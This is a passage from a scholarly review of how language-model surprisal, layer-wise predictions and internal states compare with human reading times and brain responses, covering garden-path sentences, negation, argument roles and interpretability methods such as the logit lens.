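In self-paced reading, a long pause may mean that a reader is slow to recognise a word or is rethinking the whole sentence. Eye tracking can help separate the two. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading the benchmark sentences. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models including 152 versions of Pythia, GPT-2 and several models with limited memory.

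They analysed cases where a reader's eyes moved on from a word separately from cases where the eyes went back. The table shows how much the misleading versions increased each measure, averaged over the three types, alongside the largest increase that any of the main models predicted.

| Measure | "Remained": readers | Model | Next word: readers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word, if the eyes then moved on | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
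| How often the eyes went back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Time until passing the word, if the eyes went back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted the delay fairly well when readers kept going, but it greatly underestimated how often they went back and how long they then spent rereading. Larger models and models with more training predicted smaller effects, so more powerful models seem unlikely to correct these underestimates.

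The researchers compared garden-path words with words from ordinary sentences that had the same GPT-2 surprisal, to test whether reading time per bit rises so steeply for very surprising words that a straight line fitted to ordinary text underestimates it. For words of 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past the following word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences. No single curve can fit both times, because the surprisal was the same. If GPT-2's probabilities are close to readers' own, this is very good evidence that something besides surprisal causes the extra delay.

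Timkey and colleagues argue that the probabilities probably are close, because surprisal predicts the delay when readers' eyes move on. That inference is less secure. A reader who assumed the right structure from the beginning, or who never noticed a problem, would have had no reason to look back. When readers kept going, the sentence may therefore have failed to mislead them, so predicting the delay well in those cases is little evidence of what misled readers expected. The estimates are also imprecise. The 17-millisecond delay has a 95% interval from 6 to 27 milliseconds, so a predicted delay half as long would also have fitted.

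The experiment shows that most of the extra time comes from only some of the readings. An account of garden-path sentences has to explain why a reader sometimes moves past "remained" with a delay of under 20 milliseconds and at other times goes back to reread, which takes much longer.

### Training GPT-2 on the delays

All of these studies tested models trained on text and found that the models' surprisal was too low. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether any language model could have the right surprisal, and tried to make one. They trained GPT-2 further on the benchmark's reading times to bring the delays calculated from its surprisal closer to the human delays.

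In early attempts, the predicted delays grew in an unintended way. The model lowered the surprisal of the ordinary words, which raised the estimated reading time per bit of surprisal and so lengthened the predicted delays. To prevent this, Yoshida and colleagues penalized changes to that estimate. They tested the model on held-out sentences that shared neither the misleading verb nor the critical words with any training sentence. The table shows how much of the human delay the smallest GPT-2 predicted on the word after "remained".

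| Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| fed | 7% | 73% |
| found | 19% | 83% |
| attacked | 15% | 73% |

The 7% for "fed" means the human delay was about 14 times the predicted delay. This is half the ratio that Huang and colleagues' figures give for GPT-2. The difference may come partly from the data, since Yoshida and colleagues excluded pauses longer than 3 seconds, while Huang and colleagues excluded only those longer than 7 seconds.

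After training, the model also ranked the three types in the same order as readers did. Its surprisal fitted three sets of reading times for ordinary text better than before, although the model had become worse at predicting the text (its perplexity on the Natural Stories Corpus rose from 53 to 80). Its score on a grammar test fell only from 82% to 80%.

These results refute the claim that no language model's surprisal could produce delays of this size. They also weaken the argument that surprisal theory must be wrong because so many models have failed, since those models all learned from text in broadly similar ways.

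However, it is hard to believe that anyone's expectations match the new model's probabilities. Its predicted delay for "fed" sentences rose about tenfold. If each bit of surprisal still added roughly the same delay, the extra surprisal in the misleading version must have risen from around 4 bits to around 40, which would make "remained" about a trillion times less likely than in the clear version. Researchers could test this by asking people to continue "The girl fed the lamb". If even one person in a hundred continued it as though someone had served her the lamb, the structure would account for less than 7 bits of the extra surprisal.

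### What the trained model may have learned

Yoshida and colleagues also trained models on one type of sentence and tested them on the others. Training on "fed" sentences alone raised the predicted delay from 10 to 52 milliseconds for "found" sentences and from 18 to 49 for "attacked" sentences. They take this as a sign that the model had learned something general about garden paths.

A shallow rule could have the same effect. In all three types, the misleading version has a second verb right after "the lamb", with no earlier "who was", "that" or comma to signal it. A model could assign higher surprisal to any second verb that lacks such a marker. This would explain why the predicted delays for "found" and "attacked" were almost equal, even though readers in the benchmark slowed more than twice as much for "attacked".

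Timkey, Dillon and Linzen's parser study happens to contain the materials for a test. To obtain correct structures for their parser, they replaced each misleading verb with one that allows only the right structure, as in these examples:

- The suspect ~~sent~~ **given** the file deserved further investigation.
- The suspect ~~showed~~ **said** the file deserved further investigation.
- Because the suspect ~~changed~~ **died** the file deserved further investigation.

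The new sentences have no marker, but their verbs rule out the wrong structure. A model that had learned what misleads readers should predict a much shorter delay for "deserved" after "given" than after "sent", while one that relied on the marker's absence would predict a long delay after both.

The better fit to ordinary text is the strongest sign that the model learned something about reading, because the training included no ordinary passages. It could be a side effect of making the model a worse predictor, since weaker models often fit reading times better. One of Yoshida and colleagues' other experiments counts against this. They trained GPT-2 on pairs such as these:

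- The reporter that the senator attacked ...
- The reporter that attacked the senator ...

Readers are slower on "attacked" in the first sentence. Many researchers attribute this to the effort of recalling "the reporter" from further back, not to prediction. The untrained model predicted a small difference in the opposite direction, and after training, even the best model captured only 22% of the human delay. Perplexity on Natural Stories rose here too, from 53 to 70 for the smallest model, but the fit to ordinary reading times got worse in most cases. Making the model worse at prediction was therefore not enough to improve the fit.

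Yoshida and colleagues included these relative clauses to check whether their method could make a model imitate any delay. The result is reassuring, and the smaller amount of training data doesn't explain it, because models trained on a single type of garden path, with about as many sentence pairs, still captured 54% to 73% of the delay for that type. However, the garden-path analysis included the surprisal of the preceding words and the relative-clause analysis didn't, so the two tests were not equally easy.

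On this evidence, the trained model isn't right for the right reasons. As with the models trained on cloze answers, a match produced by training reveals little about the process. If readers slow down because they rebuild the sentence, the model has learned to represent the effort of rebuilding as a low probability. It would then predict the delay correctly but misrepresent what readers expected. Yoshida and colleagues did not examine what had changed inside the model.

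### Whether any result could refute surprisal theory

Yoshida and colleagues draw the uncomfortable conclusion from their own success that a flexible enough model may be able to supply a probability distribution that fits almost any set of reading times. Surprisal theory allows this because it requires only that some distribution predict human effort, without specifying where that distribution comes from.

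The problem is easy to see with a formula. Suppose that each bit costs *b* milliseconds and that readers take *d* milliseconds longer on a word than they would if it were certain. The theory fits perfectly if the word's probability is

P(w | c) = 2^(−d/b)

The formula can match any delay above zero with a valid probability, and the other possible words can share the remaining probability. With *b* set at 2, for example, a delay of 200 milliseconds requires a probability of 2^(−100). The formula can fail only when researchers measure several continuations of the same context and the probabilities needed to match the delays add up to more than one. This rarely happens, because most experiments measure one or two continuations per context.

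One remedy that Yoshida and colleagues propose is to require that the probabilities come only from natural text, or from no more text than a person encounters. Cotterell's demand that researchers say what a model's probabilities are supposed to approximate has a similar purpose. Either restriction would make surprisal theory falsifiable, and its predictions under them have so far failed. The LSTM trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia and the parsers trained on 100 million words of child-directed speech, subtitles, stories and encyclopedia articles all greatly underestimated the delays. A defender could still reply that people learn differently from the same amount of text, so the restriction would also have to cover the method of learning.

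The other remedy is to treat the probabilities as a claim about what is in readers' minds. Readers would then have to hold the competing structures in mind at the same time, with the probabilities the theory assigns them, and brain recordings could in principle show that they do not. This would also force a choice between surprisal and reanalysis, because a reader who already has the correct structure in mind has no need to build it. Both accounts could be true if surprisal theory describes only what readers compute, since reanalysis could then be how they compute it.

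Eye movements suggest that readers sometimes don't have the correct structure in mind at all. If they always held both structures and gave the correct one a low probability, "remained" should cause a sizeable delay nearly every time. Instead, the long delays occur when readers look back. This evidence is not decisive, because readers' eye movements vary from one occasion to the next even when the text is simple.

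## Sentences where word association and meaning point to different words

Researchers can write contexts that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, so that word association favours one continuation and comprehension favours another. After "A robin is not a ...", for example, "bird" is the more closely associated word, but "tree" makes the sentence true. The bees sentence can't separate association from comprehension, because "hive" is both closely associated with "bees" and a sensible ending.

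### How to build and score a pair

One way to build a pair is to reverse who does what:

- The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served.
- The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served.

Waitresses usually serve customers, so "served" should be more probable in the first sentence. The two contexts contain exactly the same words. A program that only added up how closely "served" is associated with each of them would therefore give it the same probability both times. The score is the difference in surprisal:

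effect = surprisal(served | reversed roles) − surprisal(served | usual roles)

If a model gives "served" a probability of 1/4 with the usual roles and 1/16 with the roles reversed, the effect is 4 − 2 = 2 bits. The scored word is the same in both sentences, so its frequency cancels out.

Negation pairs are harder to score because they compare two different words. A model might prefer "bird" to "tree" after "A robin is not a" partly because one word is more common in its training text. Including the affirmative sentence solves this problem, as these invented probabilities show:

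| Context | bird | tree | Preference for "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a ... | 1/4 | 1/1,024 | 8 bits |
| A robin is not a ... | 1/16 | 1/256 | 4 bits |

This model fails a test of accuracy, which requires the true word to be more probable than the false one, because "bird" is still more probable after "not". But it passes a test of sensitivity, which requires only that "not" raise the probability of the true word relative to the false one. Any fixed advantage that "bird" has from its frequency appears in both rows, so subtracting one row from the other removes it.

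A pair can rule out only the shortcuts that its author had in mind. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy and colleagues named three that a program might use to judge whether one sentence follows from another:

| Shortcut | Sentence | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: accept any sentence made of the same words | The actor was paid by the judge | The actor paid the judge |
| Subsequence: accept any unbroken stretch of the sentence | The nurse near the pilot laughed | The pilot laughed |
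| Constituent: accept any complete phrase or clause within it | If the singer left, the band stopped | The singer left |

All three usually give the right answer in ordinary text.

### What people do

People also seem to fail some of these tests at first. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) showed participants simple sentences one part at a time and asked them to judge whether each sentence was true. They recorded the brain's response from about 250 to 450 milliseconds after the last noun, roughly the period of the N400.

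| Sentence | True? | Response to the last noun |
|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird | yes | smaller |
| A sparrow is a vehicle | no | larger |
| A sparrow is not a bird | no | smaller |
| A sparrow is not a vehicle | yes | larger |

The response depended on whether the two nouns matched, not on whether the sentence was true. Fischler and colleagues concluded that people first understand the statement being denied ("A sparrow is a vehicle") and only then take the denial into account. This would also explain why people usually take longer to judge a true negative sentence than a false one.

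Such sentences are odd, however, because people rarely have a reason to say that a sparrow is not a vehicle. Nieuwland and Kuperberg later used more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". *Informative Use of Negation* lists their study among three in which the N400 was sensitive to negation when the context gave a reason for it. It also lists three others, including the one by Fischler and colleagues, in which negation had no effect. So people can use "not" quickly, but they don't always do so.

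Chow and colleagues (2016) found that the N400 to "served" was about the same when the roles in the waitress sentences were reversed, but people's answers in the untimed cloze task changed. Ettinger calculated in *What BERT is not* (2019) that a verb's cloze probability was on average 0.233 higher in the context that suited it than in the reversed one.

The early response was still sensitive to some changes in context. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) describes a comparison from the same experiments in which replacing one noun, as in "which illustrator the author had hired" and "which readers the author had hired", did change the N400. When people first respond to a verb, they seem to take account of who is involved before who did what to whom. Roles may need more time to affect the response. In Mandarin, Chow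 and colleagues found that reversing the roles did affect the N400 when a phrase such as "that evening" came between the nouns and the verb.

The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues say that comprehension is often "good enough". On their account, people don't always work out a sentence's full structure. They may settle for a meaning that suits their purpose, using rules of thumb such as taking the first noun as the doer or choosing the more plausible event. People who hear "The dog was bitten by the man" sometimes report that the dog did the biting. The readers who answered that the girl had fed the lamb may have made a similar mistake.

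Lee (2025) offers another explanation for the N400 results in *Context-Driven Expectations in Real-Time Sentence Processing*. Lee argues that people generally represent the context correctly and that errors tend to arise later, when they have to fit a new word into a context that gave them only weak expectations. No verb is very likely after "which waitress the customer had", so a reader might not expect "served" at all, yet find it easy to accept once it appears because it goes so well with both nouns. On this view, the N400 results reflect a shallow response to the word after it appears rather than a shallow prediction of it.

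Which explanation is right affects how we should judge a language model. A model produces one set of probabilities for each context, so it has no early and late stages to compare with a reader's. A model that gives "served" the same probability in both sentences resembles the N400 but not the cloze answers, and one that strongly prefers the usual roles does the reverse. If Lee is right, the N400 does not measure prediction here, so equal probabilities would not resemble human prediction at any stage.

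### BERT and GPT-2

Ettinger adapted three sets of sentences from N400 experiments to test BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill gaps in text. BERT had to predict the last word of each sentence. The smaller version has 110 million parameters and the larger one 340 million.

Both versions always gave the true word a higher probability than the false one on sentences like "A robin is a ...", but never did so on sentences like "A robin is not a ...". The larger version's five most likely words after "A robin is not a" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

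The test may be unfair, although the result looks like complete blindness to negation. BERT learned to predict what people write, and people deny things that someone might believe, as in "A whale is not a fish". They rarely deny that a robin is a tree. A program that understood "not" perfectly could therefore still expect "bird" more than "tree" in a sentence that somebody had written. Ettinger makes a related point, that models learn whichever cues best predict text and that negation often doesn't help much.

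The results for Nieuwland and Kuperberg's sentences fit this explanation. On the natural negative sentences, the smaller model preferred the true word 88% of the time and the larger model 100%. On less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ...", both models scored 0% again. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements were more common in the training text. Only 16 of these items were tested, so one or two sentences could change the percentages considerably.

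BERT did better on the waitress sentences. The larger version gave the verb a higher probability in the suitable context for 86% of items, and the smaller version for 75%. But the difference was more than 0.01 for only 43% of items with the larger version and 32% with the smaller, while the average difference in people's answers was 0.233. "Served" was also the most probable word in both versions after "which waitress the customer had", even though its probability was much lower there than in the suitable context.

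Ettinger used another set of items to test whether BERT could infer what a sentence was about. In one item, a man complains that he can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing "that ...", where people expect "lipstick". The larger BERT had the expected word among its top five for 53% of these items. When Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, which destroys its meaning but keeps its associations, the figure fell to 39%, about three-quarters of its original level. Some of the items BERT still got right contain very distinctive words, such as "touchdown" before "football".

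Lee and colleagues compared models with the N400 across several kinds of change. They calculated the surprisal effect for three sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa.

| Change | Example | People's N400 | Models' surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the nouns | which customer the waitress / which waitress the customer ... served | little or no change | small effect, none in the smallest GPT-2 |
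| Change the verb form | The hearty meal was devoured / devouring | little or no change | largest effect |
| Replace a noun | which illustrator / which readers the author had hired | clear change | larger effect than swapping |

Tested on only the first and last rows, the smallest GPT-2 would have looked much like a person in the first half-second of reading, but it differed from people in the middle row. People's early response was weak for both changes to the roles, but the models responded weakly to one and strongly to the other. Lee and colleagues infer that the models rely on cues from particular words, whereas people use a more general representation of roles.

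The comparison in the middle row is less well controlled than the other two. "Devoured" and "devouring" are different words, so their frequencies don't cancel out, and "was devoured" may just be a more common sequence than "was devouring". But this supports the researchers' main point, since a model could pass by favoring the more common sequence, without using the fact that meals don't eat.

### Impossible and unlikely events

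In 2023, Kauf and colleagues compared sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Models usually gave the possible event a higher probability, but they were worse at telling likely events from unlikely but possible ones. Lee and colleagues point out that the success depended on pairing a living participant with an inanimate one, so a model could pass by learning only that people buy things and laptops don't.

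In these pairs, the possible event was also the typical one. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) added events that were possible but unusual, and varied how closely the critical word was related to the rest of the sentence. For "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...", "doctor" is typical, while "patient" and "guest" are unusual but possible. "Medication" and "stamp" are impossible, because neither can discover anything.

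They tested dozens of base models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 154 English pairs of each type. The table shows how often the models gave the possible sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

| Possible word | Impossible word | Range across models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 96–100% | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 86–98% | 98% |
| patient | medication | 69–79% | 79% |
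| guest | stamp | 68–85% | 79% |
| guest | medication | 17–43% | 31% |

When the impossible word was related to the sentence and the possible one wasn't, every model chose the impossible word more often than not. On the 57 Mandarin pairs, scores ranged from 22% to 50%. Larger models did no better. In the Pythia family, training made the result worse. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's score on this comparison fell from 47% before training to 28% at the end, while its score for "doctor" against "stamp" rose from 42% to 99%.

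The models have some information about what is possible. "Guest" and "stamp" are both unrelated to the sentence, so relatedness should not favour either, yet every model scored well above chance on them. Michaelov and colleagues describe an earlier test by Jones and colleagues that also balanced relatedness. In one item, a camper without a pillow fills a sweater with "leaves" or "water". On average, GPT-3 gave the possible option a higher probability, but BERT and RoBERTa did not do so consistently. Models seem to use information about both relatedness and what is possible, with relatedness usually having more influence when the two conflict.

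Word frequency complicates this conclusion. In a regression across the English items, Michaelov and colleagues found that models did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common. The effects of relatedness remained when they controlled for frequency, but the test statistics for frequency were larger. The exact percentages might therefore change if the two words in each pair were equally common.

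It is also uncertain how people's expectations would compare. People rated the impossible English sentences as less plausible than the possible ones, so the models' probabilities differ from considered human judgement. But people's first reactions may differ from that judgement. Metusalem and colleagues studied a story about an art museum in which the narrator waits "in a long ...". Both "painting" and "toothbrush" are impossible there, and participants were equally unlikely to suggest them, but people's responses during comprehension favoured "painting". Readers' first reactions might favour "medication" in the same way.

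### Negation in newer models

Models have improved greatly since BERT, but negation still causes errors. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They wrote 162 questions in four formats each, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...". For every item, they compared each model's scores for two words, one correct with "not" and the other correct without it.

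| Measure | Range across six models |
|---|---|
| Correct word preferred, without "not" | 92–97% |
| Correct word preferred, with "not" | 45–58% |
| "Not" shifts the preference in the right direction | 95–98% |

The models' results look like guessing on the measure in the middle row but are nearly perfect on the measure in the last row. Both can be true because "not" can reduce the preference for the wrong word without reversing it, as in the robin example.

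Even the middle row shows that "not" has a large effect. Llama 3.1 was right 95% of the time without "not". If it had ignored the word, it would have given the same answers with it and been right only about 5% of the time, but it was right 51% of the time. The sensitivity score is lenient because it counts a shift of any size. These models clearly respond to negation, but not strongly enough to answer reliably.

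In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions from six existing benchmarks, producing items such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". They tested several models, including two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. For the questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form, they checked whether its answer changed when the question was negated.

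GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Across all eight models, the figure ranged from 37% to 71%. When models did change their answers, they nearly always chose something of the right kind, such as another city. They repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. We would expect this if "not" had to overcome a strong association between "capital of Spain" and "Madrid". If a model used its knowledge that Madrid is the capital to rule Madrid out, we would expect it to repeat the answer less often when it had been more confident.

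No people answered the questions, so these results don't show how models compare with people. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands of correct answers, and a person reading quickly might miss the "not" or assume it was a mistake. A model trained to be helpful might do the same. Both companies also had stronger models by the time the paper appeared.

### Measuring probabilities or asking questions

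Most of the tests above used a model's probabilities directly, whereas Yoon and colleagues asked questions and examined the answers. Hu and Levy (2023) compared these methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. To test whether a model has learned that a plural subject needs a plural verb, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Or the researcher can quote the fragment and ask which word is most likely to come next. To answer the question, a model must both have learned the rule and be able to report what it would predict.

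Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 models on predicting words, choosing plausible words and judging grammar. In one task, the models had to choose between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Measuring the models' word probabilities directly generally gave results as good as or better than asking them questions. The two methods agreed less as the questions became less like ordinary next-word prediction. A wrong answer is therefore not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

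The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at following instructions. But the distinction between prompted answers and next-word probabilities still matters for interpreting Yoon and colleagues' findings. They show how the models behave when someone asks a negative question, which is important to users, but they are weaker evidence about whether the models' next-word predictions reflect negation. Researchers often have to rely on prompting to study commercial models, because companies withhold the probabilities.

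Newer models may have been trained on published test sentences. The sparrow sentences have been in print since 1983, and papers about BERT's failures quote the robin sentences along with the correct answers. To avoid this problem, Hu and Levy added 222 items from news articles published in March 2023, after their models' training data had been collected. For roles and negation, researchers can write new pairs with the same structure, such as "which patient the nurse had bandaged" and "which nurse the patient had bandaged". If a model does much better on the old sentences than on equally difficult new ones, it has probably memorised some of the old ones.

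Comparisons should also give people and models the same task. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared "The lawyer saved the author" with "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning, and "The author saved the lawyer", which has the opposite meaning. About 120 people rated the similarity of such pairs, and on average they gave higher ratings to pairs with the same meaning. The researchers also compared the patterns of internal activity that the sentences produced in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. In all four models, these patterns were more alike for sentences with opposite meanings but the same grammatical form than for sentences with the same meaning.

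The contrast is striking but indirect, because the models were not rating similarity. In GPT-2, for example, the researchers measured activity at the full stop, where the model predicts how the text continues. It can do this well even if sentences with the same meaning don't produce similar patterns of activity overall. Denning and colleagues also found that some parts of BERT did distinguish the roles. A more direct comparison would have people and models complete the same text, such as "The author was saved by the lawyer. The one who had been in danger was the ...".

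### What a pass or a failure establishes

Failing one of these tests shows that some other influence outweighed meaning in the sentences tested. The model may still have information about meaning, as the sensitivity scores for negation show. A failure shows that the model differs from people only if people doing the same task under similar conditions would have passed.

Passing rules out the shortcut that the pair controls for, but the model may be using another. A program that ignores word order would fail when "waitress" and "customer" are swapped. One that counts short sequences would still pass by looking only at the noun nearest the verb, because "the waitress had served" is probably more common in ordinary text than "the customer had served".

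Ettinger's results suggest that the smaller BERT may have done something similar. When she replaced "customer" with "one", to give "which one the waitress had ...", the share of items with an expected verb among the model's top five fell only from 27% to 26%. For the larger model, it fell from 38% to 18%, so that model was using both nouns. The two models' scores on the original pairs, 75% and 86%, do not show this difference.

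A new construction can separate the nearest noun from the subject:

- The waitress who greeted the customer then served ...
- The customer who greeted the waitress then served ...

"Served" fits the meaning of the first sentence better, but it is more closely associated with the nearest noun in the second. A model that passed on the original pairs and failed on these could not reliably track who does what. If it passed on both, researchers would still have to test passives, questions and verbs that are rarer in its training text. They should also test negation on more than one set of sentences, since BERT could score 100% on one set of negative sentences and 0% on another.

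## Looking inside the model

A model could pass every test about waitresses and customers by using a shortcut nobody had thought of. If the model is free to download, researchers can also look for the shortcut in its computation. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, its internal state at that point. The list has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 5,120 in Pythia-12B.

A model's internal states can provide three kinds of evidence. The states may correlate with measurements of people. Researchers may decode information from them, such as whether the subject is plural. Or researchers may change a state and find that the prediction changes too. Only changing the state can show that the model uses the information.

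Suppose that after "The key to the doors", an invented model stores two numbers, *s* for the subject and *n* for the nearest noun. Each is 1 for a plural and −1 for a singular. The model then chooses a verb by this rule:

score(are) − score(is) = 2n + 0s

| | *s* (subject) | *n* (nearest noun) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the verbs people choose | high | lower |
| Can a researcher decode singular or plural from it? | yes | yes |
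| Effect of reversing its sign | none | the model switches verbs |

The model stores the right information, which matches people's choices, but it still predicts "are" because *s* has no effect on the output. In a real model, such information might be a by-product of another computation, or it might matter only for a later word.

### Layers and human measurements

To get word probabilities from an intermediate layer, researchers often use the logit lens. A model normally multiplies the state from its last layer by a large table of numbers, the output matrix *W*, to get a score for each token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the state *h* from an earlier layer and skips the layers in between:

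P_layer(w | c) = softmax(W × h_layer), read off at w

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* to find out whether large models fit reading times poorly at every layer or only at the last. They tested 21 models on 15 datasets. One of the measurements came from the Maze task, in which a reader chooses between two possible next words and so has to fit each word into the sentence before moving on. The table shows how much the predictions improved when surprisal from each fifth of the layers was added, averaged over the models. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

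| Measurement | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass duration, Dundee | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| N400, a 2007 study | 0.9 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 23.2 | 27.7 |

Early layers fitted the fast measurements best, and late layers fitted the slow ones best. The two Natural Stories rows use the same texts, so the choice of text cannot explain why one peaks in the early layers and the other in the late layers. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer instead of its last, larger models generally fitted the human data at least as well as smaller ones, except for Maze times on Natural Stories.

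Picking the best layer favours large models, because they have more layers to pick from. Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore counted how many internal layers beat the best last-layer result in the same model family. In models with over a billion parameters, typically around 80% of the layers did, so the result does not depend on a few layers that happened to score well. But the share varied, and on the Dundee data none of Pythia-1B's layers beat the best last-layer result.

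The early layers of a large model, like small models, may fit reading times because their surprisal resembles that of a simple word-pair model. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from deeper layers was less like that of a word-pair model, with a correlation of −0.92 between depth and resemblance. Michaelov and Levy found that word-pair counts fit eye movements unusually well. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers, like readers with limited working memory, make little use of context.

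The method used to read a layer's predictions can also change which layers fit the human data best. Kuribayashi and colleagues repeated the analysis with the tuned lens, which adds a translation step for each layer and trains it to reproduce the last layer's predictions. The results mostly matched those from the logit lens. But for N400 data from the UCL sentences, the logit lens gave the best fit in the first fifth of the layers (57, against 32 in the last fifth), while the tuned lens gave the best fit in the last fifth (37, against 11 in the first).

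Later work has partly confirmed the pattern. Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) found that later layers estimated the difficulty of syntactically challenging sentences better than early layers did, though they still underestimated it. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, tested 12 models with up to 72 billion parameters on people reading English as a second language. They summarised each model by the average position of its useful layers:

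depth = Σ (k × gain from layer k) / (N × Σ gain from layer k)

*N* is the number of layers, so a depth of 0.5 means that the gains centre on the middle of the model. For readers with large vocabularies, the depth was greater for total time on a word than for first-pass duration in all 12 models. For first-pass duration, the depth was greater for readers with small vocabularies than for readers with large ones in 10 of the 12 models, but the average difference was only 0.024, or about two layers in an 80-layer model. Hayakawa and Saggion warn against treating layers as stages of human thought. Choosing the best layer only slightly improved predictions of reading times on texts left out of the fitting.

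### Predicting brain activity

Other researchers use all the numbers in a model's internal state instead of converting them to one probability. They fit a regression that predicts reading times or brain activity from these numbers, then test it on new data. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that larger models, which are also better at predicting words, gave better predictions of both. Some researchers took this as a sign that the models' design resembles human language processing.

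Larger models also have longer lists, which give the regression more numbers to work with. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, separated the two explanations with untrained Pythia models, whose parameters still had their random starting values. These models have learned nothing about language, but their states still differ from word to word and carry traces of earlier words, which a regression can use.

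Predictions from untrained models also improved with size on most datasets. To isolate what training added, Lin and colleagues then subtracted each untrained model's score from that of its trained counterpart, for five datasets at four depths. In 14 of the 20 comparisons, training added significantly less in larger models. For three datasets, including both sets of brain scans, training's contribution fell to zero at a few billion parameters.

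This undermines the argument from size, but large trained models may still contain information relevant to the brain. A long random list may already capture the simple properties that a regression can use, such as which word appeared and where, leaving less for training to add.

*Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) removed one linguistic property at a time from a model's states and measured how much the match with brain recordings changed. Removing syntactic properties had the largest effect on how the match varied across layers. This helps identify what the states and the recordings have in common, though the model might still make its predictions without that information.

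*Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) compared how well whole states and surprisal predict eye-tracking data. In English, states from early layers predicted first-pass duration better, but surprisal predicted total reading time better, even though it is a single number. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, single numbers often did as well as whole states or better. A good fit to one measurement in English is therefore weak evidence for a general claim that the states are human-like.

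### Decoding a prediction before it is finished

The logit lens can also show how a prediction develops. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used it to compare GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa layer by layer. GPT-2's and Pythia's final probabilities correlated at 0.92, but Pythia's rose gradually, while GPT-2's and RoBERTa's changed sharply at the last layer.

They then examined each layer's ten most likely tokens for 2,398 contexts from the Provo Corpus. One context describes Easter Island's ecosystem as "suffering from the effects of ...". In Pythia's early layers, the lens returned mostly strings of brackets and other symbols. By the last layer, the list included "climate" and "disease". GPT-2's first layer already gave "the" and "a".

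For each layer, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues calculated the share of these tokens that were real words. In Pythia, the share began very low and levelled off around layer 10 of 13. In GPT-2, it stayed fairly high, dipped just before the end and then rose sharply. In RoBERTa, it fell in the middle layers and recovered later. They conclude that models that produce similar probabilities compute them in very different ways, which would be a case of multiple realisability.

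Part of the difference may come from the lens, however. Training fits the output matrix only to the last layer, so the lens isn't guaranteed to give a meaningful result at earlier layers, as Tsipidi and colleagues point out. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to turn words into states and states into scores, while Pythia uses a separate matrix for each step. The lens can therefore produce a word from an early GPT-2 state even if the model has computed very little, or nonsense from an early Pythia state even if it holds useful information. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also think the separate matrices explain Pythia's low starting point.

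A lens can be trained to correct for such mismatches, but some of the answer may then come from the training rather than the model. Newer tools are designed to follow the model's own computation more closely. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe improvements to Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which is based on how small changes in a state affect later ones. They report that their version more reliably shows the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, but they present the work as preliminary. Even an accurate reading of a state doesn't show whether the prediction depends on the information found there.

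### Finding the features behind a prediction

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, tested this dependence with garden-path sentences. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M and repeated most of the experiments with Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 30 times as many parameters. They cut off each sentence at the point where two structures were still possible:

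| Opening | Continuation for the misleading reading | Continuation for the other reading |
|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | , | was |
| The guitarist knew the song | . | was |

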